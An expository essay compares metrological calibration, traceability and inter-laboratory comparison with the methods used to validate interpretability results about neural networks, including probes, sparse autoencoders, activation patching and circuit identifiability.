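# Metrological traceability and inter-laboratory comparison as models for validating interpretability

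## How measurement science and interpretability research each establish a result

Metrology is the science of measurement and its application. Its practical purpose is to let people rely on measurements that others made with instruments they have never seen. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and most other current AI systems. Interpretability researchers also want others to rely on their findings. If a company reports that it looked inside a model and found no sign of deception, regulators and customers have to decide how much to trust that report, usually without being able to repeat the work.

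Since the nineteenth century, metrologists have built up institutions, documents and habits for establishing results. Interpretability researchers have no agreed way to certify a finding, but some of the obvious remedies, such as testing methods on models with known contents or having several groups study the same model, look much like what metrologists already do. How far the resemblance goes depends on the details of both practices.

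### One thermometer reading

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national measurement laboratory of the United States, kept a mercury thermometer, serial number 274762, marked every 0.1 °C from −1 °C to 51 °C. *Assessment of Uncertainties of Liquid-in-Glass Thermometer Calibrations* (Wise, 1994) gives part of its record. In a bath of melting ice, whose temperature is 0 °C to within 0.005 °C, the thermometer read about −0.13 °C. The error was larger than one scale division, and neither the thermometer's appearance nor the steadiness of its readings would have revealed it.

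*Calibration* exposes an error like this. In the procedure Wise describes, NIST's staff first inspected a thermometer under a microscope and rejected it if they found a defect, such as a piece of glass in the capillary. They then took a reading in ice. For higher temperatures, they put the thermometer in a stirred liquid bath beside a platinum resistance thermometer, which infers temperature from the electrical resistance of platinum. Another NIST laboratory had already calibrated the platinum thermometer on the International Temperature Scale of 1990, which is used worldwide. The staff read the platinum thermometer three times and the mercury thermometer twice, then averaged each set. The difference between the averages was the correction to add to later readings. For thermometer 274762, the correction at the ice point was about +0.13 °C.

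OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM, 2012), the field's standard dictionary, defines calibration as establishing how an instrument's readings relate to the values of a standard, with the uncertainties of both. Changing the instrument so that it reads correctly is a separate act called *adjustment*. Calibrating a thermometer against a platinum standard therefore leaves the thermometer unaltered. The platinum standard has itself been calibrated against another standard. A result has *metrological traceability* when an unbroken chain of documented calibrations connects it to a reference.

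A corrected reading is still slightly uncertain, and NIST also estimated by how much. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), or GUM, describes *measurement uncertainty* as the doubt that remains, after measuring, about the true value of the *measurand*, the quantity someone intends to measure. Part of the uncertainty for NIST's thermometers was scatter in the corrections. Between about 1972 and 1982, staff repeatedly calibrated 274762 and a second thermometer of the same type as if a customer had sent them in. The roughly 600 corrections that Wise analysed, at temperatures from 10 °C to 50 °C, typically varied by 0.005 °C or 0.006 °C. The rest of the uncertainty came from uneven temperature in the bath, a small spread in the ice point, and the calibration of the platinum thermometer. Wise combined all these into an uncertainty of 0.018 °C for thermometers of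 this type between 0 °C and 50 °C. Roughly speaking, the true temperature should lie within 0.018 °C of the corrected reading 95 times in 100.

So the error that calibration removed was about seven times as large as the remaining uncertainty. The scatter of repeated readings would not have revealed this error, because a person could have read instrument 274762 in ice all afternoon and obtained nearly the same wrong value each time. Metrologists call this *repeatability*, which is agreement between measurements made over a short time with the same procedure, people, instrument and place. *Reproducibility* is agreement when the place, people and instruments change, and testing it takes a second laboratory.

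NIST and Canada's National Research Council (NRC) ran such a test on liquid-in-glass thermometers. Hill, Gee and colleagues (2009), in *NIST-NRC Comparison of Total Immersion Liquid-in-Glass Thermometers*, report that both institutes calibrated the same 16 thermometers at five temperatures each, between −38 °C and 305 °C. In five of the 80 resulting pairs, the two institutes differed by more than their combined uncertainty. If the uncertainty statements were sound, about four such differences would be expected, since the margin is meant to hold 95% of the time. The comparison was meant to check the uncertainty claims, and it could do so because the institutes would have disagreed far too often if either had overlooked a large source of error.

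NIST has since stopped calibrating liquid-in-glass thermometers, though it still compares other laboratory thermometers with a platinum standard in stirred baths. Several institutions support this kind of calibration. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French name), created by the Metre Convention of 1875, coordinates measurement between countries. National metrology institutes such as NIST, the NRC and Britain's National Physical Laboratory keep their countries' measurement standards and calibrate other people's instruments against them. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), run by eight international organisations, maintains the VIM and the GUM. Both documents are still changing. A draft of the next VIM, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), was open for public comment until July 2026, and BIPM's *GUM* page lists a 2026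 amendment on nonlinear measurement models.

### What interpretability research produces

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It calculates these probabilities in 12 layers, using about 124 million numbers. Training, rather than a programmer, set these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the model's predictions. A researcher can therefore inspect every number exactly and still not know how the model arrives at an answer. A thermometer presents the opposite difficulty, because people understand what it does but can't be sure that its reading is accurate.

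Much of the research on GPT-2 small concerns *indirect object identification* (IOI), the simple task of predicting the name of the person who receives something in a sentence. After the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary", the indirect object, than to "John". The task is a convenient test case because only one of the two candidate names makes sense, experimenters can produce thousands of variants by swapping names, places and objects, and the difference between the two names' scores gives a single number to track.

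Any explanation of a model starts from its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular text. At the final "to" of the IOI sentence, for example, GPT-2 small has a list of 768 activations after each layer. A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to recover some property from such a list, such as whether the right answer is the first or second name in the sentence. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the probe cannot establish whether the model uses it.

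With a probe, the researcher decides beforehand what to look for, whereas the items in a *feature dictionary* come from training and the researcher interprets them afterwards. A second, smaller network, often a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few items from a list of thousands. The researcher then looks at the texts on which an item is active and labels it with a guess about what it stands for. An item that is active whenever a person's name occurs for the second time, as "John" does in the IOI sentence, might get the label "repeated name".

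To find out what the model uses, researchers intervene. In *activation patching*, they replace one internal activation with its value from another input and record how the output changes. For IOI, they could run the model on a second sentence in which Mary gives the apple, so the right answer is John. They would then copy one component's output from that run into the original run and measure how much the margin in favour of "Mary" shrinks. A large drop is evidence that the component carries information about who is giving and who is receiving.

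Many such experiments together may support a claim about a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that is supposed to carry out the behaviour. The components are mostly attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. In the circuit proposed for the IOI task in 2022, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others pass that fact to the end of the sentence, and a last group copies the remaining name into the output. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling the rest of the network and measuring how closely the circuit's behaviour matches that of the whole network, a property called *faithfulness*.

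By analogy with the thermometer, someone outside the research group who has to decide whether to believe in this circuit could ask three questions: whether the method has been tested on a network whose mechanism was already known, how much the faithfulness score would change with different sentences or a different way of disabling the other heads, and whether a second group starting from scratch would find the same heads. A careful team may answer some of these in its own paper, with its own code and its own choice of score. But no institute holds a standard for such claims, and there is no counterpart to the GUM for stating their uncertainty.

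### Earlier calls for a metrology of AI

The idea of applying metrology to AI predates most of this work. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) argued that a benchmark, a fixed set of test items for scoring AI systems, is a measuring instrument that researchers use without stating its precision. Their example was WS353, a set of 353 word pairs. Between 13 and 16 people had rated each pair for similarity from 0 to 10, and researchers scored a program by how well its ranking of the pairs correlated with the average human rating. Four published systems scored 0.739, 0.784, 0.810 and 0.841, which looks like steady progress.

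Welty and colleagues then correlated each system with each human rater separately. A single system's score varied by about 0.4 between the least and the most favourable rater, and in pairwise significance tests none of the four systems differed reliably from any other. They also had new raters score the same word pairs. The new averages correlated well with the old ones (0.87), but some pairs' averages changed substantially, such as "Arafat" and "peace", which fell from 6.73 to 1.19.

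The conclusion that WS353 cannot separate the four systems is probably too strong. The reported figures are consistent with a test that treats each system's scores as an independent sample, although all the scores depend on the same raters. A paired comparison would have been more sensitive. The order of the four systems also stayed the same in two new rounds of rating. The criticism of research practice is harder to dismiss, because researchers had been comparing programs to the third decimal place without reporting the precision of the instrument.

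*Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) reviews work at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national metrology institute, most of it on machine learning as a part of measuring systems. One example is a thermocouple, an electrical thermometer, containing a small metal ingot that melts at a known temperature. A learning algorithm detects the melting in the signal, and the device can then correct its own drift. Here the network or algorithm is part of the instrument, and the metrologist has to work out how much uncertainty it adds. Adel and colleagues also discuss methods for explaining what happens inside neural networks, and they write that explainable AI "supports metrological traceability" because it aims to provide reference standards that make a system's decisions understandable. They name no such standard in that passage,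 however, and they seem to use the word more loosely than a metrologist would in calling a platinum thermometer a standard.

The broadest call for better metrology came from a conference in Singapore in April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The resulting list of research priorities, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), has a separate heading for metrology in AI risk assessment. Song, Xue and colleagues write that current approaches "generally lack standardisation, repeatability, and precision", and that benchmarks and audits often fail to measure what they are supposed to, especially with abstract properties such as deception. They argue that better metrology would allow firmer comparisons between systems and smaller safety margins. Interpretability appears in a different chapter, among the techniques for verifying that a system meets its specification.

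Benchmark scores, risk audits and the error of a learned thermometer correction all describe an AI system's output. A claim about a circuit describes how the system produces that output, and whether the same methods apply is an open question. JCGM's definition of measurement is broad enough to include neural networks, because the process may be computational and the object may be virtual. In OIML's edition of the VIM, however, measurement does not apply to *nominal properties*, which have no magnitude, such as the sequence of amino acids in a protein fragment. The margin between "Mary" and "John" has a magnitude, and so does the drop in that margin when a researcher patches one head. The claim that these particular heads make up the mechanism seems closer to the amino-acid sequence, and it is much less clear what "plus or minus 0.018" would mean for it.

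## What an interpretability result claims to measure

A steel bar one metre long grows by about 0.012 mm for each degree of warming. "The length of this bar" therefore covers a range of about a tenth of a millimetre between 15 °C and 25 °C. That difference matters to a machinist working to a hundredth of a millimetre, though not to a carpenter with a tape measure, so engineers specify lengths at 20 °C. The ends may also not be quite parallel, and a finer definition would have to say where on them to measure.

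JCGM defines *definitional uncertainty* as the part of measurement uncertainty that results from the finite detail in the definition of the measurand, and adds that it is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand. Only a more detailed definition can reduce it, not a better instrument. For a thermometer in melting ice, definitional uncertainty is tiny because everyone agrees well enough on what "the temperature of the bath" means. For "the circuit that performs the IOI task", it could be larger than all other sources of uncertainty combined.

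### Length, hardness and blood group

Calipers, a ruler and a laser interferometer work in different ways, but people expect their measurements of a length to agree, because the definition of length doesn't depend on any of these instruments. If two measurements differ by more than their uncertainties, at least one is wrong.

Rockwell hardness, by contrast, is defined by the procedure that measures it. A machine presses a diamond cone into metal with a small force, increases the force, returns to the small force, and measures how much deeper the cone now sits. On the C scale, the result is 100 minus one point for every 0.002 mm, so a steel in which the cone sits 0.08 mm deeper scores 60. Changing the force or replacing the cone with a steel ball would change the quantity being measured, and softer metals have a separate scale that uses a ball. Engineers can use the score without believing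 in a true hardness behind it, because the test is quick, laboratories that follow the same standard get similar results, and long experience has shown how the scores of steels relate to strength and wear.

A blood group is a nominal property, like the amino-acid sequence of a protein fragment. Group A is neither more nor less than group B, but a laboratory can still get a patient's group wrong, and it can estimate how often that happens.

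Until recently, metrology had few terms for nominal properties. The draft fourth edition from ISO/IEC has a chapter on them, in which laboratories *examine* a nominal property instead of measuring it. The chapter includes entries for the uncertainty, calibration and traceability of examinations. When one commenter proposed widening the definition of "quantity" to include nominal properties, JCGM's working group refused because a "nominal quantity" would go against a century of usage. The concepts are still unsettled. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the working group kept an existing definition of examination uncertainty from clinical laboratory science, partly because metrologists could not agree on a new definition of measurement uncertainty. The relevance of uncertainty in AI classification and examination tasks was one of the main points at a November 2025 workshop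 on AI, according to the same minutes.

### Where interpretability results belong

A probe's accuracy, like Rockwell hardness, is a definite number once the measurement procedure is fixed. For a probe, that procedure includes the kind of classifier, the texts used to train it and the texts used to test it. A faithfulness score is likewise definite once the researcher has chosen how to disable the network outside the circuit and how to compare the outputs. Experiments cited in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that changing either choice can change the score considerably for the same circuit. This variation is acceptable, as it is among the several hardness scales, provided that researchers report which method they used.

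Other results are more like blood groups. In 2024 Anthropic published a feature dictionary for its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The best-known feature was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its activity on a given text is a number, but "This feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge" is a nominal claim. Such a claim is harder to check than a blood group, because a laboratory chooses from a short agreed list of groups, while the number of possible labels is unlimited. A researcher who has looked at too few texts about Alcatraz, for example, could not rule out the label "landmarks of San Francisco".

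*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a neuron's label affects whether the model looks biased. A model translating an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish has to choose a gender, and one neuron drives its choice of the masculine. In the toy training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, so the labels "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron's activations equally well. If the right label is "doctor", the model infers gender from profession, which looks like bias. If it is "male", the neuron only expresses a gender that the model has already determined. A sentence about a woman doctor might distinguish the two labels, but more text like the training data would not.

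"These heads perform IOI" is a nominal claim too, since it picks one set of attention heads out of the more than 10⁴³ possible sets in GPT-2 small. The word "perform" adds a causal claim that the model produces its answer through these heads. A faithfulness score is evidence for both claims but is not equivalent to either.

### The argument for calibrating interpretability

The case for applying the metrological model to interpretability can be set out in four steps:

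1. An interpretability method reports a property of a model.
2. The definition of this property is good enough for two people to mean the same thing by it.
3. Some reference can realise the property, as melting ice realises 0 °C.
4. Researchers can therefore calibrate the method against that reference.

An interpretability method may not be reporting a property of the model, and a well-known study from neuroscience shows a similar problem. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found regions of the brain that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and trained a probe on the activations to tell positive reviews from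 negative ones. The probe did better than chance, although the network had never learned anything about language.

The likely explanation is that the words of a review carry its sentiment, and some of this information survives even random scrambling. The probe's accuracy was therefore a real property of the activations, but it would have been a mistake to report it as something the network had learned to compute. Chemists guard against a similar mistake by running a blank, a sample without the substance they are looking for. *The Dead Salmons* similarly recommends applying the same method to a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. With such a control, it seems safe enough to assume that the method measures something about the trained model.

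Whether a reference can realise the property depends mostly on how the property is defined. Researchers can build networks with known contents, but such a network can serve as a standard for "the mechanism" only if people agree on what counts as a mechanism.

### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the field's usual criteria pick out a single explanation. It uses networks small enough for a computer to check each candidate explanation. The first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

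An explanation of this network consists of an algorithm made of logic gates and a statement of where each gate is in the network. More than one algorithm computes XOR, including "(A or B), and not (A and B)" and "(A and not B), or (B and not A)". These give identical answers through different intermediate results, so it makes sense to ask which of them the network uses.

Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues imitated this approach by searching every possible subset of neurons and connections for those that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then looked for logic gates that fitted the activations of each remaining neuron. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

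Other researchers use *causal abstraction*, which starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for it in the network. They guess which neurons hold each intermediate result, then test the guess with a kind of activation patching. They replace those neurons' activations with the values from another input, and the output should change as it would if they had made the same replacement in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for their XOR network. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm's intermediate results to neurons that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

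As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanations. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

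These totals probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and many of the 85 circuits may differ only by a neuron or connection that has little effect. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong circuit has few chances to fail. When the researchers trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions, which suggests that a more demanding task allows fewer explanations.

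The success of both algorithms is harder to dismiss. Two people could give different accounts of how this network computes XOR, each with a perfect score and no experimental mistakes. By the standard we apply to thermometers, they would not be measuring the same thing.

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model in this way, and Méloux and colleagues say their results may not hold for language models. They did search the last few layers of a bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any working circuit for the earlier layers would therefore have at least that many continuations.

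For language models there is also a proof, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of a network that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output, and if the right answer leads the alternatives by some margin, small differences in output do not change the prediction. The proof establishes that such circuits exist, but not how often a researcher's search would find them.

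A model may sometimes do the same thing in more than one way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites research on Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta, in which several pathways wrote the answer into the output in parallel. Two teams that each found one of these pathways would both be right, but would be wrong to call it the only circuit. A better definition that requires all the pathways could fix this. Circuits that look different might also perform the same computation, which is the possibility in that paper's title. But *Explanation Multiplicity*, whose experiments varied seven choices in the analysis, reports that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Whether different circuits amount to one computation is therefore an open question for language models, and it seems to need an answer case by case.

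### Agreement between learned instruments

Another way to approach the definition is through the instruments. If independent instruments agree, this is some reason to think that there is a definite quantity for them to agree about. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, turns this into a condition on quantities that people read off trained models. A measurement is *stable* if any two models that come out of the same training procedure, with the routine variations that the procedure allows, assign about the same value to the same observation. In symbols, and leaving out the conversion of raw observations into each model's inputs, the condition is

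m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

for all admissible models m₁ and m₂, all observations o, and all contexts c in which the quantity keeps its meaning. No test of a single model can establish this.

As an example, Žliobaitė trained two linear models to infer temperature from a public set of chemical air-quality sensor readings, giving them different but overlapping sets of sensors. She trained both on data from an earlier period and tested them on data from a later one. They had similar average errors, similarly reliable stated confidence and similar sensitivity to added noise, so they were interchangeable by the usual tests. But the difference between their readings varied systematically with the true temperature, and Žliobaitė concludes that the learned measurement was not well defined.

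That is a strong conclusion to draw from two models with sensors chosen for the demonstration. She acknowledges that temperature itself was never in doubt. With a good thermometer beside the sensors, one could plot each model's errors and correct them, much as NIST corrected its mercury thermometers. Stability matters more where there is no independent reference, as with a label on an item in a feature dictionary. A researcher who wants to know whether the item belongs to the model can do little better than train another dictionary and see if the item reappears. Lee and colleagues mention a "refusal" feature, found in chat-formatted text, that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

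Agreement would not prove a label right, since two dictionaries may share a flaw. Before comparing results, researchers also have to decide which variations are admissible. Physics establishes that calipers and a laser both measure length, but researchers have not agreed whether a circuit or feature result should stay the same when the training text, the random starting point or the way of disabling a head changes. Until they do, it is unclear what a disagreement between two groups means.

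### Unstated assumptions

Some of this vagueness would disappear if researchers stated what has to be true for a score to support their claim. Economists who estimate the effect of a policy are expected to state these conditions, which they call *identification assumptions*. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes the same rule for interpretability papers that make causal claims. For the IOI circuit, the assumptions would include that the heads account for every route by which the model solves the task, that patching does not activate an otherwise unused route, and that the margin between the two names captures the behaviour of interest. A large patching effect does not establish any of these assumptions.

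Lin and Liu audited ten papers, including several of the best known in the field, and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. The table gives their other findings by type of method. The second-to-last column counts papers that used a validation score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions. The last column counts papers that did this but included some caveats.

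| Method | Papers | Some discussion of assumptions | Partial sensitivity analysis | Score in place of assumptions | The same, with caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Activation patching | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal abstraction | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Probing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 10 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

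The two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were both critiques of existing methods.

One person coded the ten papers, which Lin and Liu picked rather than drew at random, so the counts cannot be generalized to the field. A follow-up on 30 papers used two coders, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions, but an abstract is very unlikely to contain one. The coders also agreed on only 57% of the papers when judging whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the coders.

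The missing section heading is a weak criticism, since six of the ten papers discussed some assumptions somewhere. More seriously, five papers gave a score instead of an argument, so a reader knows what the researchers measured but has to guess what that measurement is supposed to represent.

### Fixing the procedure

A defender of the metrological model can reply that hardness has no method-free definition either, and that metrologists manage well without one. Interpretability researchers could likewise agree on a set of IOI sentences, one way of disabling heads and one way of comparing outputs, and then report faithfulness under that procedure, as an engineer reports hardness on the C scale.

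*The Dead Salmons* works out a general version of this idea. The researcher declares three things: a distribution μ of questions to ask about the network, such as what the output would be with a certain head disabled; a set of admissible explanations; and a measure D of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. The error of an explanation e is its average distance from the network over these questions:

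L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)], with q drawn from μ.

Once these choices are fixed, there is a fact about which explanations have the smallest error, and researchers can estimate which ones do and state their uncertainty. The task is *identifiable* if only one explanation has the smallest error, apart from differences everyone has agreed to ignore. If several tie, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their software returned.

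The comparison with hardness is strained because circuits can tie. A Rockwell test gives one number for a piece of steel, and that number is the whole result. A fixed procedure for measuring faithfulness also gives one number for each circuit, but researchers usually want to choose a circuit, and thousands may share the best number. More varied questions may break the tie. A shorter list of admissible explanations may also break it, but the researcher has then assumed part of the answer. Asking fewer questions will not help, because an explanation that answers all of them exactly will still do so after some are dropped, and other explanations may then do so too. Researchers could also write the search program and its random seed into the procedure and accept whatever circuit it returns. Any laboratory could reproduce that result, but it would reflect the search program about as much as the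 model.

Fixing the procedure therefore makes the score well defined, but researchers can no longer claim to have found the model's own mechanism. Many researchers would accept this limit. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what a model does, whether or not it is the only such explanation. *The Dead Salmons* also favors this view, and points out that anyone who still wants the true mechanism needs evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

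This is a serious drawback for an auditor. Engineers trust a hardness number because they know how it relates to wear and strength, but no comparable record yet connects faithfulness scores to the behaviour that a regulator worries about. Such a record would also cover only tested situations, and much of the reason to look inside a model is to learn what it will do in untested ones. Explanations that score the same on every question in the procedure can make different predictions on a new one. In the translation example, a procedure that used only text where all the doctors are men would give the labels "doctor" and "male" the same score, and the auditor would still not know whether the model was biased.

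## Chains of calibration and what could stand at the top of one

A thermometer reading gets its *metrological traceability* from a chain of calibrations, but an auditor given a faithfulness score usually has nothing better to check it against.

JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability* defines traceability as a property that a result has when a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" links it to a reference, with every calibration in the chain adding some uncertainty.

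### Three links and a dairy

Suppose a dairy has to show that its milk reaches the right temperature. A national institute calibrates a platinum thermometer for a calibration company, with an uncertainty of 0.001 °C. The company keeps this thermometer for calibrating others, which makes it a *reference measurement standard* under JCGM's *[VIM3] 5.6 reference measurement standard*. The company uses it to calibrate a second platinum thermometer, owned by the dairy, and this step adds 0.01 °C. The dairy then calibrates the thermometer in its pasteuriser against its own platinum one, which adds 0.05 °C. If the three uncertainties are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

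√(0.001² + 0.01² + 0.05²) = 0.051 °C

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the last step, the dairy's own calibration. If the institute's step added no uncertainty, the total would still round to 0.051 °C, whereas halving the uncertainty of the dairy's calibration would reduce it to 0.027 °C.

Traceability is a property of readings, not instruments, although catalogues often advertise a "traceable thermometer". If an employee drops the pasteuriser thermometer on Tuesday, Monday's readings are still traceable but Wednesday's may not be, even though the instrument and certificate are the same. The chain also has to be unbroken. If the company never calibrated the dairy's platinum thermometer, the dairy can't leave out the 0.01 and claim an uncertainty of 0.050 °C, because the missing term could be any size.

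*Modelling Metrological Traceability* (2025) traces how an error passes down a calibration chain, using the example of a balance that always reads too high by the same amount. Suppose a standard weight has a certified mass of 100.000 g and the balance shows 100.003 g. The owner therefore subtracts 0.003 g from every later reading. If the weight's true mass was 99.999 g, the balance reads 0.004 g too high, and every corrected mass will be 0.001 g too large. Repeated weighing won't reveal this error, but it cancels when the owner subtracts one object's mass from another's, so the difference can be correct even though both masses are wrong.

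The definition requires the chain to be "documented", which is unusual for a scientific concept. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* attributes this requirement to the need for audits, since people base decisions on measurements and someone has to be able to check each stage. The dairy can't inspect the institute's laboratory itself, and *Provenance in the Context of Metrological Traceability* (2025) notes that people further down a chain typically lack details of the work above them. They rely on certificates, and on accreditation bodies that regularly assess the laboratories issuing them.

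### Records, reruns and accuracy

Traceability requires that it be possible to reconstruct where data came from, and that someone calibrated the methods that produced the data. The OIML Bulletin (2025), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology, calls the first requirement *trackability*. Good records meet only that requirement, though they are easy to mistake for traceability.

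A case from length measurement shows the difference. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (Abramyan, Ala'anzy and Saeed, 2026) describes software that records every arithmetic operation in a calculation, so that someone else can rerun it years later. Abramyan and colleagues tried it on the measurement of a gauge block, a 7 mm piece of tungsten carbide used as a length standard. Canada's NRC had measured the block by counting wavelengths of laser light, and had published the calibrated wavelengths of its three lasers. But seven of the calculation's thirteen inputs were missing from the publication, including the temperature, pressure and humidity of the air, so Abramyan and colleagues had to supply them. They chose one of the seven, a fraction of an interference fringe, to make the answer agree with the published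 length.

The software replayed this calculation exactly and returned a block length 2 nm greater than 7 mm. This worked as a demonstration of record-keeping, and Abramyan and colleagues acknowledge the assumed values, the circularity and the lack of an uncertainty. The result has little standing as a measurement, however. The refractive index of air changes by about one part in a million per degree, so an error of 1 °C in the assumed air temperature would shift the computed length by about 7 nm.

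Interpretability researchers increasingly publish their code, random seeds and exact model version. Another group can then reproduce the same faithfulness score, which helps to catch mistakes and undisclosed choices. But if the method is biased, the second group's score will have the same bias.

Traceability also does not guarantee accuracy. JCGM notes that a traceable result may contain mistakes or be too uncertain for its purpose. A user of NIST's thermometer 274762 who subtracted the 0.13 °C ice-point correction instead of adding it would get −0.26 °C for melting ice, even if every certificate was in order. Conversely, an uncalibrated thermometer may happen to be right. Laboratories keep checking after a calibration partly because traceable results can be wrong. Under an older NIST definition, quoted in *Provenance in the Context of Metrological Traceability*, traceability exists only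 while evidence is collected "on a continuing basis". A laboratory can collect this evidence by measuring the same object from time to time with both its main standard and an independent control. A growing difference between the two results shows that something has changed.

### When there is no unit at the top

The dairy's chain ends at the kelvin. Since 2019 the kelvin has been defined by fixing the value of the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy. Institutes can't calibrate a thermometer directly against a definition, so they also need a *realisation*, a physical arrangement that produces known temperatures. The International Temperature Scale of 1990 describes one for practical use. It assigns temperatures to the melting or freezing points of pure substances (29.7646 °C for gallium, for instance) and uses platinum thermometers to interpolate between them.

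Antibodies against a virus have no such definition. They are a mixture of molecules that differs from patient to patient, and laboratories detect them in several ways. In December 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) established an international standard for antibodies to SARS-CoV-2, made of freeze-dried plasma from people who had recovered from COVID-19. The WHO assigned each ampoule 250 international units of neutralising activity. The number is arbitrary, but laboratories that had reported results on unrelated scales could now calibrate against the same plasma. When a WHO standard runs low, several laboratories measure its replacement against the old one to preserve the unit.

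In laboratory medicine, the standard ISO 17511 sets out what a chain can look like depending on what is available at the top. These are the main cases:

| Top of the chain | Example |
|---|---|
| An SI unit, realised with a pure substance and a primary procedure | Glucose |
| A reference procedure that defines the quantity | Activity of the liver enzyme ALT |
| An agreed material with an assigned value, but no reference procedure | Chorionic gonadotropin, the hormone that pregnancy tests detect |
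| Only the manufacturer's own calibrator | The tumour marker CA 125 |

The 2020 edition also allows for a protocol by which manufacturers align their tests with one another when there is no common standard.

So the lack of an SI unit for faithfulness or feature strength does not rule out traceability in interpretability, since an agreed procedure or object would do. At present most interpretability results belong in the last row of the table, because each group relies on its own code and choice of test sentences. Moving up a row would make results comparable without settling what they mean. Similarly, a patient's antibody level in international units can't be used to judge protection from infection until someone has followed enough patients to learn how the two are related.

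### How anyone trusted the first thermometer

A calibration chain needs something at the top that people already trust. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang asks how people established this for temperature. A mercury thermometer works if mercury expands evenly as it gets warmer. To test this, one would plot the mercury's volume against its temperature, but measuring the temperature requires a thermometer one already trusts.

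Trying several liquids doesn't help much. Suppose we use ice and steam to mark 0 and 100 on a mercury thermometer and a water thermometer, and divide both scales evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the water thermometer reads about 26. From 0 °C to 4 °C, the water thermometer's reading falls as it warms, because water contracts over that range. Each liquid expands evenly by its own scale, so we can't tell from either scale alone which one to believe.

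Chang answers that people started with something imperfect and used it to build an instrument that could correct it. At first they had only their sense of hot and cold. They accepted early *thermoscopes*, tubes that showed rising and falling temperature without numbers, because these mostly matched what people felt. But the same lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water. A thermoscope gives one level for that water, so people came to trust it over touch.

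Thermoscopes in turn helped to find fixed points by showing which events always brought the liquid back to the same mark. Boiling water was less dependable than people had hoped, since it could be more than a degree hotter in a glass vessel than in a metal one. In the 1770s a committee of the Royal Society recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead. Two fixed points made it possible to build thermometers with numbered scales, and people then had to deal with the differences between their readings.

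In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress on this without assuming he knew any true temperature. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers filled to different densities continued to agree, so he preferred air. His requirement is close to Žliobaitė's condition that models from the same training procedure should give the same reading. Thermodynamics later supplied a concept of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. The definition now at the top of the chain came last, about three centuries after Fahrenheit made his thermometers.

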